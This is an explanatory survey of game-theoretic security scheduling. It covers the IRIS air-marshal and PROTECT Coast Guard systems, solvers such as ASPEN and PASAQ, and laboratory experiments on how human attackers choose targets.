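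*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which ERASER-C returns coverage that no real schedule can provide. There are five flights and three teams, the possible tours are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1, and no flight may carry more than one team. Each flight belongs to two tours, so if every tour has a probability of 1/2, every flight appears to have a coverage of 1, which is what ERASER-C returns. But two tours with no flight in common take up four of the five flights, which leaves no tour for the third team. One flight always goes without marshals, so the best coverage the service can give all five is 4/5. The attacker loses 1 if he meets marshals and gains 5 if he doesn't, so he would lose 1 under ERASER-C's solution but gains 0.2 on average under the best real schedule.

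This example relies on the rule of one team per flight, since three teams could otherwise cover all five flights by putting two teams on one of them. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives an example that doesn't need this rule. It has three teams and six flights, which form two separate rings of three. Each flight has a calculated coverage of 1, but the teams can cover at most five of the six.

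When every tour is one flight out of the country and one flight back, outbound and return flights alternate around a ring, so no ring can have an odd number of flights. That made ERASER-C safe for simple international trips, as long as the teams were interchangeable. When teams can fly different tours, even round trips can produce coverage that no schedule can deliver. In another example from Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, A and B are outbound flights and C and D are return flights. One team can fly A–C or B–D, and the other can fly A–D or B–C. If each team tosses a coin to choose its tour, the coverages add up to 1 on every flight. But however the coins fall, one flight gets both teams and another gets none. Kiekintveld and colleagues knew that ERASER-C had such limits, and reported that on realistic data simple methods of drawing schedules came close to the coverage it had calculated.

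### Building the list of schedules as needed

To guarantee a correct answer, a solver has to work with joint schedules, which set out what all the teams do at once. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues estimate that 100 flights, with three flights to a tour, allow up to 100,000 tours and more than 10^43 ways to assign ten teams to them, which is far too many to list.

Only a few of them are necessary, however. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, uses the fact that a lottery over at most n + 1 joint schedules can produce any achievable coverage of n flights. For 200 flights, 201 joint schedules are enough if one can find the right ones. The solver that Jain, Kardeş and colleagues built, called ASPEN, searches for them with a technique known as column generation:

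1. Start with a handful of joint schedules and find the best lottery over those alone. This is the master problem.
2. Calculate a price for each flight, which is how much the defender would gain from a little more coverage there.
3. Among all legal joint schedules, find the one whose flights have the highest total price. This is the subproblem.
4. If adding that joint schedule would improve the lottery, add it and return to step 1. If not, the lottery is already optimal.

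In the ring of five flights, suppose the solver starts with the joint schedule of tours 1–2 and 3–4. Flight 5 has no marshals, so the attacker chooses it, and it is the only flight with a price above zero. The subproblem therefore returns a joint schedule that includes flight 5, such as 1–2 and 4–5, which leaves out flight 3. The best lottery now uses each joint schedule half the time. Flights 3 and 5 now have prices above zero, so the next joint schedule covers both, and the steps repeat.

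| Joint schedules in use | Lowest coverage of any flight | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

This example is too small to show any saving, because the solver ends up with every joint schedule that uses two teams. In larger tests, with 200 flights, ten teams and 1,000 tours of five flights each, ASPEN generated an average of 941 joint schedules out of up to 2.6 × 10^23.

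Step 3 is the hard part because it has to find the best joint schedule without listing every possible one. ASPEN represents each tour as a path through a network, with a cost on each flight that depends on its price. Each team follows one path, and no two teams may cover the same flight. Finding the set of paths with the lowest total cost is a standard problem that good software can solve.

Column generation finds the best lottery when the attacker is assumed to choose a particular flight. As in Conitzer and Sandholm's method, every flight needs its own linear program, and ASPEN is designed to avoid solving most of them. It first relaxes the tour rules and solves this easier game with a variant of ORIGAMI. For each flight, this gives an upper limit on how well the defender could do if the attacker chose it. ASPEN then takes the flight with the highest limit and solves its program exactly.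 If the exact result is at least as good as the next-highest limit, no other flight can give the defender a better result, and the search ends. This combination is called branch and price because the solver branches over the attacker's choices and uses prices to find new schedules.

In the two-city example, the optimistic estimates are the losses from the first section: 0.50 if the attacker chooses flight 1, 1.50 for flight 3, 1.67 for flight 2 and 4.67 for flight 4. Solving the exact program for flight 1 gives a loss of 0.65. This is lower than the estimates for the other three flights, so the solver can skip their programs.

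ASPEN was also up to six times faster than ERASER-C on simple round trips, the case ERASER-C was designed for. This is partly because ERASER-C produces only coverage probabilities, and turning them into a lottery over real schedules takes a further calculation.

### When the problem is easy and when it is hard

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out which versions of the problem can be solved fast. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

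| Flights in a tour | Interchangeable teams | Teams that can fly different tours |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Two, one out and one back | Fast | NP-hard |
| Two, any combination | Fast | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If teams are interchangeable and each tour has two flights, the subproblem is to choose the best set of pairs, and computer scientists have had fast methods for that for decades. If each tour has three flights, the subproblem is to choose triples. A fast method for this would also solve a famous problem with no known fast solution, which is to decide whether some of the triples in a given collection cover every item exactly once. The hard cases remain hard even if the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss.

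Xu proved a more general result that explains the pattern. It concerns a simpler problem with no attacker, in which each target has a weight and the defender looks for the allocation that covers the most weight. For any set of rules about which targets can be covered together, a fast method for this problem gives a fast method for finding the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, whatever the payoffs, and the reverse also holds. The same is true of the best and worst Nash equilibria. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the scheduling rules, and an algorithm cannot escape it by avoiding the simpler problem. In column generation, the difficulty appears in the subproblem.

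NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. ASPEN solved large random games of the hard kind, which suggests that the worst cases are not typical, but random tours may differ from those in a real airline timetable.

### What a flight is worth

The other obstacle was the number of payoffs. Tsai and colleagues report 2,571 flights in one week between the United States and an unnamed region, for which experts would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. With IRIS, they instead answered questions about attributes such as the number of passengers, the route, and the cities at either end. A formula based on a common model of terrorism risk, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequence, then turned the attributes into payoffs for each flight. In a test run, experts entered 114 values, and this number would not grow with the number of flights. They could still change an individual flight's payoffs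 by hand, for example if there was intelligence about it.

The actual attributes and formula are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Using attributes also means that one mistake can affect many flights. If an expert misjudges how much attackers care about a particular city, the schedule is wrong about every flight that goes there, not just one. The airport example in the previous section showed how much harm a small error in the attacker's payoffs can do.

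Tsai and colleagues compared IRIS with two simpler ways of choosing tours at random, using a week of real flights, invented payoffs and an attacker who always chose his best target. For the whole region, the defender's payoff was 19% lower than with IRIS when all tours had equal chances, and 9% lower when the chances were proportional to the flights' value to the attacker. IRIS was bound to do best under these assumptions, as DOBSS was at the airport. The percentages also depend on the payoff scale's arbitrary zero point, so they are a poor measure of how much safer the flights would be. Still, the comparison suggests that much of IRIS's advantage over equal chances comes from weighting flights by value, which a planner could do without game theory.

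### IRIS in service

The air marshal service was reviewing IRIS in December 2008. Jain, Tsai and colleagues report that the service then did its own evaluation, kept the details secret, and told the researchers that the system met its requirements. According to Jain, An and Tambe (2012), in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, IRIS was used on international flights from October 2009. Their chapter names ASPEN as the solver, while the papers from 2009 and 2010 name ERASER-C, so ASPEN probably replaced ERASER-C in between.

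The early version of IRIS handled only trips with one flight out and one back. Domestic marshals often fly tours through several cities, so Jain, Kardeş and colleagues developed ASPEN. Published accounts of IRIS describe its use only on international flights, which made up about 7% of US airlines' flights in 2009.

The system that IRIS replaced already took risk into account. In January 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the service chose flights by factors related to risk, and that an independent assessment had found this approach reasonable. The benefit of IRIS would therefore be the difference between a risk-based schedule and a game-theoretic one. Nobody outside the service has measured that difference.

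GAO returned to the subject in 2016, using data from fiscal years 2010 to 2014, when IRIS was already in use. It recommended that the service make more use of risk when dividing marshals between international and domestic flights, and that it record its reasons for choosing particular international destinations. That division is made before IRIS runs, and IRIS takes the number of available marshals as given, so its schedules can't correct for having too many or too few marshals on international routes. GAO also asked the service to define its coverage score consistently and report results for every category in it. Such a score can track where marshals fly, but it can't measure whether they deter attackers.

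In 2017 GAO asked the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the air marshal service, to look for ways to measure how much its security measures deter attacks, giving priority to the air marshals. By August 2024, according to GAO (2024), the agencies had implemented 17 of the 20 recommendations GAO had made about the service since 2016. Two were no longer valid and one, about the workforce, was still open.

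The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in July 2024 that TSA could not tell how sending air marshals to the Mexican border had affected aviation security, according to GovExec's *TSA hasn't assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts air security* (2024). FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service* attributes this to TSA's failure to set "baseline quantifiable and measurable goals" for the marshals' everyday work. Each group TSA sent to the border between 2019 and 2023 had more than 200 marshals. In the IRIS model, losing that many marshals lowers the coverage of flights and raises the attacker's payoff. IRIS could calculate the increase, but only from the service's own estimates of what attackers want.

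The most recent published statement that the service used game-theoretic scheduling appears to be a passing remark by Xu in June 2016. The service keeps its scheduling methods confidential, so the lack of later news is weak evidence about whether it still uses IRIS in 2026.

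## Laboratory experiments: how people choose targets

ARMOR and IRIS both schedule against an attacker who works out the expected payoff of every target and always takes the best one. Attacks on airports and flights are too rare to show whether real attackers do this, so the USC group tested the assumption in games where volunteers were paid to play the attacker. Most did not choose as the equilibrium predicts.

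### Pirates and treasure

Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the first of these games in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010). Three pirates guard eight doors, one for each terminal at Los Angeles airport, and the player picks a door to rob. The screen shows what the player would gain at each door if it is unguarded and lose if it is guarded, along with the pirates' gains and losses. The players were engineering students at USC, 178 of them in the main experiment. Each started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point, and the average payout was $13.09.

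The researchers varied what players knew about the pirates guarding the doors. Some players had no information, some first watched where the pirates stood for five or twenty rounds, and some saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. Players in the last group knew everything the theory assumes an attacker knows. Even so, with one set of payoffs the pirates averaged −2.19 when they followed the schedule from DOBSS, the solver used in ARMOR, and −0.33 when they followed a schedule designed for less careful attackers.

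The choice of payoffs made such a result more likely. For three of the four sets, the researchers had looked for payoffs that would cause the pirates large losses after a slight departure from the attacker's best choice. The experiment shows that these losses can happen, but not how common they would be at a real airport.

### What a little noise costs

The most common model of an imperfect attacker is quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed in the 1990s. The attacker chooses better targets more often, but not always. In the notation of the first section, he attacks target t with probability

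q(t) = exp(λ · A(t, x)) / (the sum of exp(λ · A(u, x)) over all targets u).

The parameter λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always taking the best target. At λ = 1, he is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target worth one point more to him than another.

In the four-target example, the equilibrium coverage makes all the targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a quantal-response attacker picks each with probability 1/4 for any value of λ. The defender's expected loss is then the average of 0.50, 1.67, 1.50 and 4.67, or 2.08, compared with 0.50 against a perfectly rational attacker.

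The small shift of coverage that steers a perfect attacker to target 1 barely changes the choices of an attacker with λ = 1, so the loss falls only to 1.96.

A larger shift works much better. With coverage of 0.35, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.85, target 4 is worth −2.75 to the attacker, and the noisy attacker goes there less than 2% of the time. The defender loses 1.28 to the noisy attacker and 0.65 to a perfect one. The shift adds 0.15 to the loss against the perfect attacker but cuts the loss against the noisy one by 0.80.

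Rahman and colleagues prove a general result about targets that tie for the attacker's best choice. The equilibrium calculation assumes the defender gets the best of the tied outcomes, but if the attacker's choices are even slightly noisy, the defender gets their average. They also simulated attacks on two computer networks protected by decoys. Planning for quantal response, rather than for an attacker who always chooses the best target, improved the defender's payoff by 46% to 175%, including when the defender had misjudged λ. Moderately confused attackers, with λ near 0.5, did the most damage. Because these attackers were simulated, the result shows how much noise matters if it exists, and evidence from real people is needed to show that it does.

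### COBRA, prospect theory and quantal response

The schedule that did so well against the students came from an algorithm called COBRA, which changes two assumptions in DOBSS.

One change concerns what the attacker believes. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possibilities tend to treat them all as equally likely, and move away from that starting point too slowly as they learn more. This is called anchoring. COBRA assumes that the attacker sees a blend of the true schedule and an even lottery:

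believed probability = α · (even probability) + (1 − α) · (true probability).

In the four-target example, the even lottery gives every target coverage of 1/2. An attacker with α = 0.5 who faces the equilibrium schedule believes that target 4 has coverage of 0.58 instead of 0.67. The target then seems worth 1.25 to him, so he attacks it, and the defender loses 4.67. Any α above zero leads to the same attack and the same loss.

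COBRA also assumes the attacker may choose any target whose payoff to him is within a margin ε of the best. It selects the schedule that gives the defender the best worst-case result across those targets. The experiments used a margin of 2.5, with payoffs between −10 and 10.

When players had not watched the pirates, COBRA did significantly better than DOBSS with three of the four sets of payoffs. With the two sets in which mistakes hurt the pirates most, a version of COBRA that kept α fixed beat every other schedule after players had watched the pirates or seen the exact odds. The researchers had expected this version to do badly once players knew the odds. Its success suggests that people partly discount probabilities even when they are printed on the screen. However, DOBSS won significantly with the third set of payoffs when players saw the exact odds.

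In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues moved the game to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Three guards now protected eight gates, and every player saw the exact probability that each gate was guarded. At least 80 people played each game. They earned 50 cents plus one cent per point and saw their results only at the end.

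The experiment compared COBRA with two other accounts of how people choose. One was prospect theory, a standard psychological model of decisions under risk. It holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The attacker in this model still always takes the target with the highest value after these distortions. At the equilibrium of the four-target example, he would choose target 1 because he has little to lose there, so the theory predicts no trouble for the defender.

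The other model was quantal response. Its parameter λ was 0.76 when fitted to players' choices in the earlier student games and 0.55 when fitted to those in a first round of online games with 80 players. The BRQR algorithm ("best response to quantal response") then calculated the defender's best schedule against an attacker who chooses this way.

The BRQR schedules did significantly better than DOBSS with six of seven sets of payoffs and better than COBRA with five. They also beat the basic prospect-theory schedules with all seven, significantly in nearly every case. COBRA's weakness was its sharp cut-off, below which it ruled out a gate as a possible choice. One gate offered players a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, so it fell below the cut-off and COBRA covered it 5% of the time or less. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the guards lost 6 each time a player found it unguarded.

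About a third of players chose the gate that a perfect attacker would have chosen, and the quantal-response model's most likely gate was right no more often. The model was better at predicting how the other players would spread out, which matters to a defender whose worst losses come from unlikely choices.

People seemed drawn to the least-covered gate, so Yang and colleagues then added a bonus for it to the model. This improved the schedules where an attack on that gate would do the defender serious harm, and made little difference elsewhere. The US Coast Guard had by then adopted quantal response for its patrols in Boston. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) believe this was the first use of quantal response in the field (*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*).

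### Limiting the damage without a model of the attacker

BRQR is only as good as its estimate of λ, and a police force has little data from which to estimate it. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an algorithm called MATCH that needs no such estimate. It plans for a perfect attacker but limits what the defender can lose if he chooses something else. If t\* is the attacker's best target, the schedule must satisfy, for every other target t that is not fully covered,

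D(t\*, x) − D(t, x) ≤ β · (A(t\*, x) − A(t, x)).

With β = 1, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by one point can lower the defender's payoff by at most one point below what the defender planned for. The equilibrium schedule in the four-target example breaks this rule, because choosing target 4 instead of target 1 lowers the defender's payoff by 4.17 without lowering the attacker's. With a very large β, MATCH produces the equilibrium schedule again. With β = 0, it gives the same guarantee as maximin, the schedule with the best worst case over all targets.

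The table applies each method to the four-target example. COBRA uses a margin of 2.5 and no anchoring, MATCH uses β = 1, and the noisy attacker has λ = 1. Coverage is rounded.

| Method | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a noisy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| COBRA | 0, 0.58, 0.65, 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| MATCH | 0.26, 0.40, 0.53, 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
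| BRQR | 0.07, 0.46, 0.60, 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

BRQR necessarily has the lowest loss in the last column because it minimises exactly that loss. COBRA gives target 4 just enough coverage to push it outside the margin and then drops it from the calculation, although about 6% of noisy attackers still go there. MATCH does almost as well as BRQR against the noisy attacker and loses less against the perfect one.

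In an online experiment with 363 people and 104 sets of payoffs, MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in over 90% of cases. The researchers had carefully fitted BRQR's λ but had not tuned MATCH's β.

### Subjective utility

MATCH's success raised the question of whether modelling the attacker was worth the trouble. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that it was, and that the fault lay in what quantal response assumed people were trying to maximise. Expected payoff requires players to multiply probabilities by gains and losses. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen:

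S(t) = w1 · x(t) + w2 · Aunc(t) + w3 · Acov(t).

In the subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) model, the attacker chooses target t with probability proportional to exp(S(t)), where S(t) is a weighted sum of the target's coverage, the gain from a successful attack and the penalty for being caught. The weights fitted to the choices of 33 players were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the gain and 0.15 for the penalty. Ten extra percentage points of coverage therefore deterred players about as much as a gain 2.7 points smaller.

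With these weights, attackers facing the equilibrium schedule of the four-target example would mostly attack the least guarded targets. About 45% would attack target 2 and 28% target 4. Only 9% would attack target 1, which every attacker would choose in equilibrium, and the defender would lose 2.36.

SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test of fit for 51% of 100 sets of payoffs, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. Schedules based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH with 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and worse with one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and a tuned β, SUQR did significantly better with five sets and worse with three, and the other 14 showed no significant difference. Much of the gain therefore came from a better description of what players care about, which either method can use.

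In tests with 24 gates and nine guards, SUQR beat MATCH eight times and lost three when it used the weights from the eight-gate games. After the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game, it won 11 times and lost once. A transit agency can collect thousands of records of fare evasion to fit the weights, but an airport may have no attacks to learn from, and MATCH is the safer choice where there are no data.

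The evidence that people do not choose targets with perfect rationality is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods. Overlapping groups of researchers ran all these comparisons, and each paper reported that its own new method performed best. The researchers also tended to choose payoffs for which the competing schedules differed, which makes the differences between methods look larger than they would be for a typical agency.

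### Players who come back

In all these games the attacker strikes once and has no earlier attacks to learn from. Poachers and thieves return, and *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) tested what they learn. Players took the role of poachers and set a snare in one of 25 squares of a wildlife park, nine of which had a ranger. They saw the coverage, the possible gain and the penalty for every square. Each group played five rounds over about two weeks, and the researchers recalculated the patrols after every round. To keep players from dropping out, the researchers paid them 50 cents a round and $2.50 for finishing, plus a bonus for performance. An average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

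In the next round, 75% of players who had succeeded and 52% of those who had failed chose a square similar to their last one in coverage, animal numbers, penalty and distance. Success depended on that day's draw and gave players no information about the next round, for which they saw new odds anyway. Part of the gap may arise because players who prefer lightly guarded squares succeed more often and would choose such squares again regardless.

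Kar and colleagues built these habits into a model called SHARP. For each kind of square, it subtracts failures from successes, divides by the number of attacks, and averages the result over the rounds so far. Six successes and two failures in one round give 0.5. A high score makes that kind of square more attractive in the next prediction, and squares that nobody has attacked are given the scores of the most similar ones. The adjustment is small in early rounds, when the defender has seen little.

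The other models did worst in the early rounds. On one map, SUQR with a correction for how people perceive probabilities lost 5.26 in the second round, while maximin lost 0.18 and SHARP 0.10. The SUQR model had been fitted to players' responses to only a few levels of coverage, and its predictions for other levels were wrong. A park that suffered such heavy animal losses in the first months might stop using the software before it improved.

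Without the correction for how players perceived probabilities, SUQR's fitted weight on coverage came out positive, as if poachers were attracted to rangers. The correction fixed this by accounting for players treating low and medium probabilities as smaller than they were and high ones as larger, which is the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015) also reports that people's weighting of probabilities contradicts prospect theory.

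That research used a different game, in which players collected stars from six metro stations while two officers patrolled. As in the poaching game, players who had just succeeded at a station were more likely to stay there than players who had just met an officer. This pattern held at stations with many stars but not at those with few.

### Volunteers and real attackers

The players in these experiments were students and online workers playing for cents, and terrorists or smugglers may choose differently. Someone who risks death or prison has reason to think harder, and can take months to decide or consult others. Real attackers may therefore be closer to the perfect attacker than the players were.

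The best evidence on how experts choose comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who gave their 22 sets of payoffs to 27 serving and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts chose better than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77. Experts were 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate if it was worth one point more, and workers 2.2 times as likely. But the experts were still far from perfect, and SUQR schedules did better than DOBSS against them with all 22 sets, significantly so with 19. SUQR's advantage over MATCH shrank to six wins against three.

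The noise is therefore unlikely to be only carelessness among poorly paid players. The researchers had also excluded online workers who missed an obviously best gate, which left the attentive ones. However, there were few experts, and they too were playing a short game with nothing serious at stake. Analysts who study attackers may also choose differently from real attackers. In a short paper on MATCH, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) measured players' psychopathy because it predicts violent crime, but they do not report whether it affected the choice of target.

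The defender can also compare the losses from being wrong about the attacker. In the table above, a defender who uses BRQR to plan for a noisy attacker loses an extra 0.43 if he turns out to be perfect, and MATCH reduces that loss to 0.24. A defender who plans for a perfect attacker loses an extra 1.00 if he turns out to be noisy. These numbers depend on the payoffs, but an agency can make the same comparison for its own targets without knowing which kind of attacker it faces.

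Some researchers now propose language models as a substitute for human players. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) argues that models trained on large amounts of human writing can imitate human reasoning, including its biases, and so provide realistic simulated attackers. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, has language models play both leader and follower, and illustrates the idea with spearphishing, in which a sender tries to deceive a particular recipient. Researchers could test a schedule against thousands of simulated players at little cost. They could check the models against the gate games, where a useful substitute would have to spread its choices over the eight gates roughly as 80 people did. A model that passed would imitate the volunteers well, but the volunteers may not resemble real attackers.

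## US Coast Guard: boat patrols in ports (PROTECT, 2011)

The US Coast Guard sends small boats around American ports to guard infrastructure that terrorists might attack, but it has too few boats to watch even one site around the clock. In April 2011 it began scheduling its Boston patrols with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), a system it had developed with the USC group behind ARMOR and IRIS. PROTECT uses quantal response, the model of an imperfect attacker that did well in the laboratory. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, a summer 2012 article, reports that the planners considered every US port and chose Boston for its simple geography and its mix of infrastructure.

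### Patrols as timed round trips

A patrol leaves the Coast Guard's base, visits parts of the harbour and returns within a fixed time. In the researchers' first design, a boat could go from any target to almost any other. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT* why they dropped this design. It would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, even though a crew can often watch several neighbouring targets at once. The Coast Guard also thought that such detailed routes micromanaged the crews.

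The final design groups nearby targets into nine patrol areas. In each area the crew does one of several activities, which Defense Media Network lists as "query, observe, or transit". A longer activity is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves less time for other areas. In a sample schedule from An and colleagues, the boat leaves at 3 pm, goes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way. The crew does one activity in area 5 on the way out and a different one on the way back.

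PROTECT gives each patrol activity an effectiveness, the probability that it stops an attack, whereas at the airport a terminal either had dogs or did not. Shieh and colleagues describe a target worth 150 to the defender if the attack fails and −50 if it succeeds. A short activity with an effectiveness of 0.5 gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.5 · 150 + 0.5 · (−50) = 50. One with an effectiveness of 0.75 would give 100. To find a target's coverage, the software multiplies each patrol's probability by its effectiveness at that target and adds the results.

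### Shortening the list of patrols

Even nine areas allow a huge number of routes. ASPEN, the air marshals' solver, handled this by building schedules as it needed them, whereas PROTECT lists the patrols and shortens the list before solving the game. In an example from Shieh and colleagues, area 1 contains the base and targets 1 and 2, area 2 contains target 3, and area 3 contains target 4. Crews can do a quick check or a thorough one. The table gives the defender's payoff for an attack on each target, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that number.

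| Patrol | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Merged into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 quick, 2 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 | A |
| Area 1 thorough, 2 quick, 1 quick | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 | B |
| Area 1 quick, 2 quick, 1 thorough | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 | B |
| Area 1 thorough, 2 quick, 1 thorough | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 | B |
| Area 1 quick, 3 quick, 2 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 | C |
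| Area 1 quick, 2 quick, 3 quick, 1 quick | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 | C |

PROTECT counts only the most effective activity in each area, because a quick pass ten minutes after a thorough check adds little. The three patrols marked B are then equivalent, and so are the two marked C. The software merges each group into one compact strategy, which records the areas and the best activity in each but not the order. It then discards strategy A, because B is at least as good at every target and better at two of them. This reduces the six patrols to two strategies, B and C, which both stay because B protects targets 1 and 2 better and C protects target 4 better.

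To avoid writing out the full list, the software starts with the strategies that visit as many areas as possible with the shortest activities. If a patrol may last 100 minutes and the shortest activity takes 10, these strategies visit ten areas. The software then tries fewer areas with longer activities, checking each time that some route fits within the limit, and stops once every area in every strategy gets the most effective activity. For patrols of up to 90 minutes in Boston, this cut memory use from 540 MB to 20 MB and computing time from 30 seconds to 11. For longer patrols, the full list was too large.

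Dropping A is safe if the attacker always picks his best target. Against a quantal-response attacker, it can slightly lower the defender's payoff, because a weakly guarded minor target can draw attacks away from more important ones. Suppose an attacker with λ = 1.5 chooses between two targets worth 0 and −2 to him, and 0 and 2 to the defender. He picks the second about 5% of the time. If a more thorough check lowers its value to him to −2.5 and raises the defender's payoff there to 2.5, some of those attacks move to the first target, and the defender's expected payoff falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

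After solving the game, PROTECT turns the compact strategies back into routes. If strategy B has a probability of 30%, each of its three patrols gets 10%. This even split makes the boats' movements as hard to predict as possible. The software then randomly draws a patrol and a starting hour for each day.

### PASAQ: solving the game against an imperfect attacker

When the attacker follows quantal response, his choice depends on the coverage of all the targets at once. The defender's expected payoff is a fraction,

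(the sum of w(t) · D(t, x) over all targets t) / (the sum of w(t) over all targets t),

where w(t) = exp(λ · A(t, x)) is the weight the attacker gives to target t. As a function of the schedule, this fraction can have several peaks. BRQR, the algorithm from the online experiments, climbs from many random starting points and keeps the highest peak it reaches, which may not be the highest there is. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, found that its schedules became much worse as the number of targets grew. For PROTECT they developed PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response).

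PASAQ repeatedly asks whether any schedule can give the defender a payoff of at least r. Since the weights are all positive, multiplying through by the bottom of the fraction turns the question into whether some schedule x satisfies

the sum of w(t) · (D(t, x) − r) over all targets t ≥ 0.

If so, the best payoff is at least r, and if not, it is less than r. Each answer halves the range that can contain the best payoff, a method known as binary search. In the four-target example with λ = 1, the search can start with the range between a loss of 5.20, which an even lottery gives, and a loss of 0, the best imaginable result.

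| Loss tested | Can a schedule achieve it? | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | Yes | 0 to 2.60 |
| 1.30 | Yes | 0 to 1.30 |
| 0.65 | No | 0.65 to 1.30 |
| 0.97 | No | 0.97 to 1.30 |
| 1.14 | Yes | 0.97 to 1.14 |
| 1.06 | No | 1.06 to 1.14 |
| 1.10 | Yes | 1.06 to 1.10 |

The true minimum is 1.08, the figure for BRQR in the previous section.

Each term of the sum now depends on the coverage of a single target, but it is still a curve. PASAQ divides the range of coverage from 0 to 1 into equal segments and replaces the curve with a straight line on each. With ten segments, a coverage of 0.25 fills the first two and half of the third. Whole-number variables force the solver to fill the segments in order instead of starting with whichever helps most. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the same type of problem that DOBSS solves, and rules about which patrols are possible are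 easy to add.

Yang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the segments and the final width of the search range. The guarantee is loose because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with λ and the spread of the attacker's payoffs, and that could reach several billion with Boston's values. The experimental evidence is more useful. In random games with λ = 0.76, PASAQ with more than ten segments did almost as well as GOSAQ, a more exact method that becomes very slow with scheduling constraints. PASAQ took less than four minutes with 200 targets and 12,000 possible allocations.

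### Choosing the payoffs and the noise

A contractor's risk analysts gave each target in Boston a value based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. ARMOR and IRIS had separate payoffs for the attacker, but the first version of PROTECT assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An and colleagues write that they chose this for simplicity, because separate payoffs would have required more work with experts, and that the Coast Guard planned to relax the assumption later.

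Assuming a zero-sum game is also cautious. Against a perfect attacker, the best schedule is then maximin, the one with the best worst case. If the attacker turns out to want something else, the defender will do at least as well as planned. But a defender who assumes a zero-sum game cannot steer the attacker towards a target that only the attacker values, as the defender does with target 1 in the four-target example.

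Nobody had data on how accurately terrorists choose targets in a harbour, so the researchers could not fit λ as they had for volunteers. Instead, they simulated attackers using Boston's payoffs. At λ = 4 the attacker concentrated on a single target, and at λ = 0.5 he chose almost at random. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour advised allowing for a broad range, so the researchers settled on 0.5 to 4. They computed the best schedule for each value they considered in that range and tested it against attackers with values across the range. The schedule designed for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff.

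The figure of 1.5 is therefore a hedge that depends on the range and on treating every value in it as equally likely. It implies that the attacker is about 4.5 times as likely to choose one target as another worth one point less to him. The figure for the Israeli intelligence experts in the previous section was 2.5, but the comparison is rough because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs.

### Simulated attacks on Boston

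Shieh and colleagues compared PROTECT's schedule with one from DOBSS, which assumes a perfect attacker, and with two simpler schedules, one that gave every patrol the same chance and one that assumed the attacker picks targets at random. The simpler schedules did well only when the attacker chose at random. PROTECT's schedule did better than DOBSS's throughout the range from 0.5 to 4, including against attackers much more or less accurate than PROTECT assumed.

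The researchers then added errors in coverage, because crews may have to leave a patrol for an emergency. In one test, each target's coverage could be up to 0.1 higher or lower than planned, and in another, up to 0.2. Both schedules lost value, but DOBSS's lost more. PROTECT's schedule now did better at every value of λ tested, and its lead grew with the size of the error.

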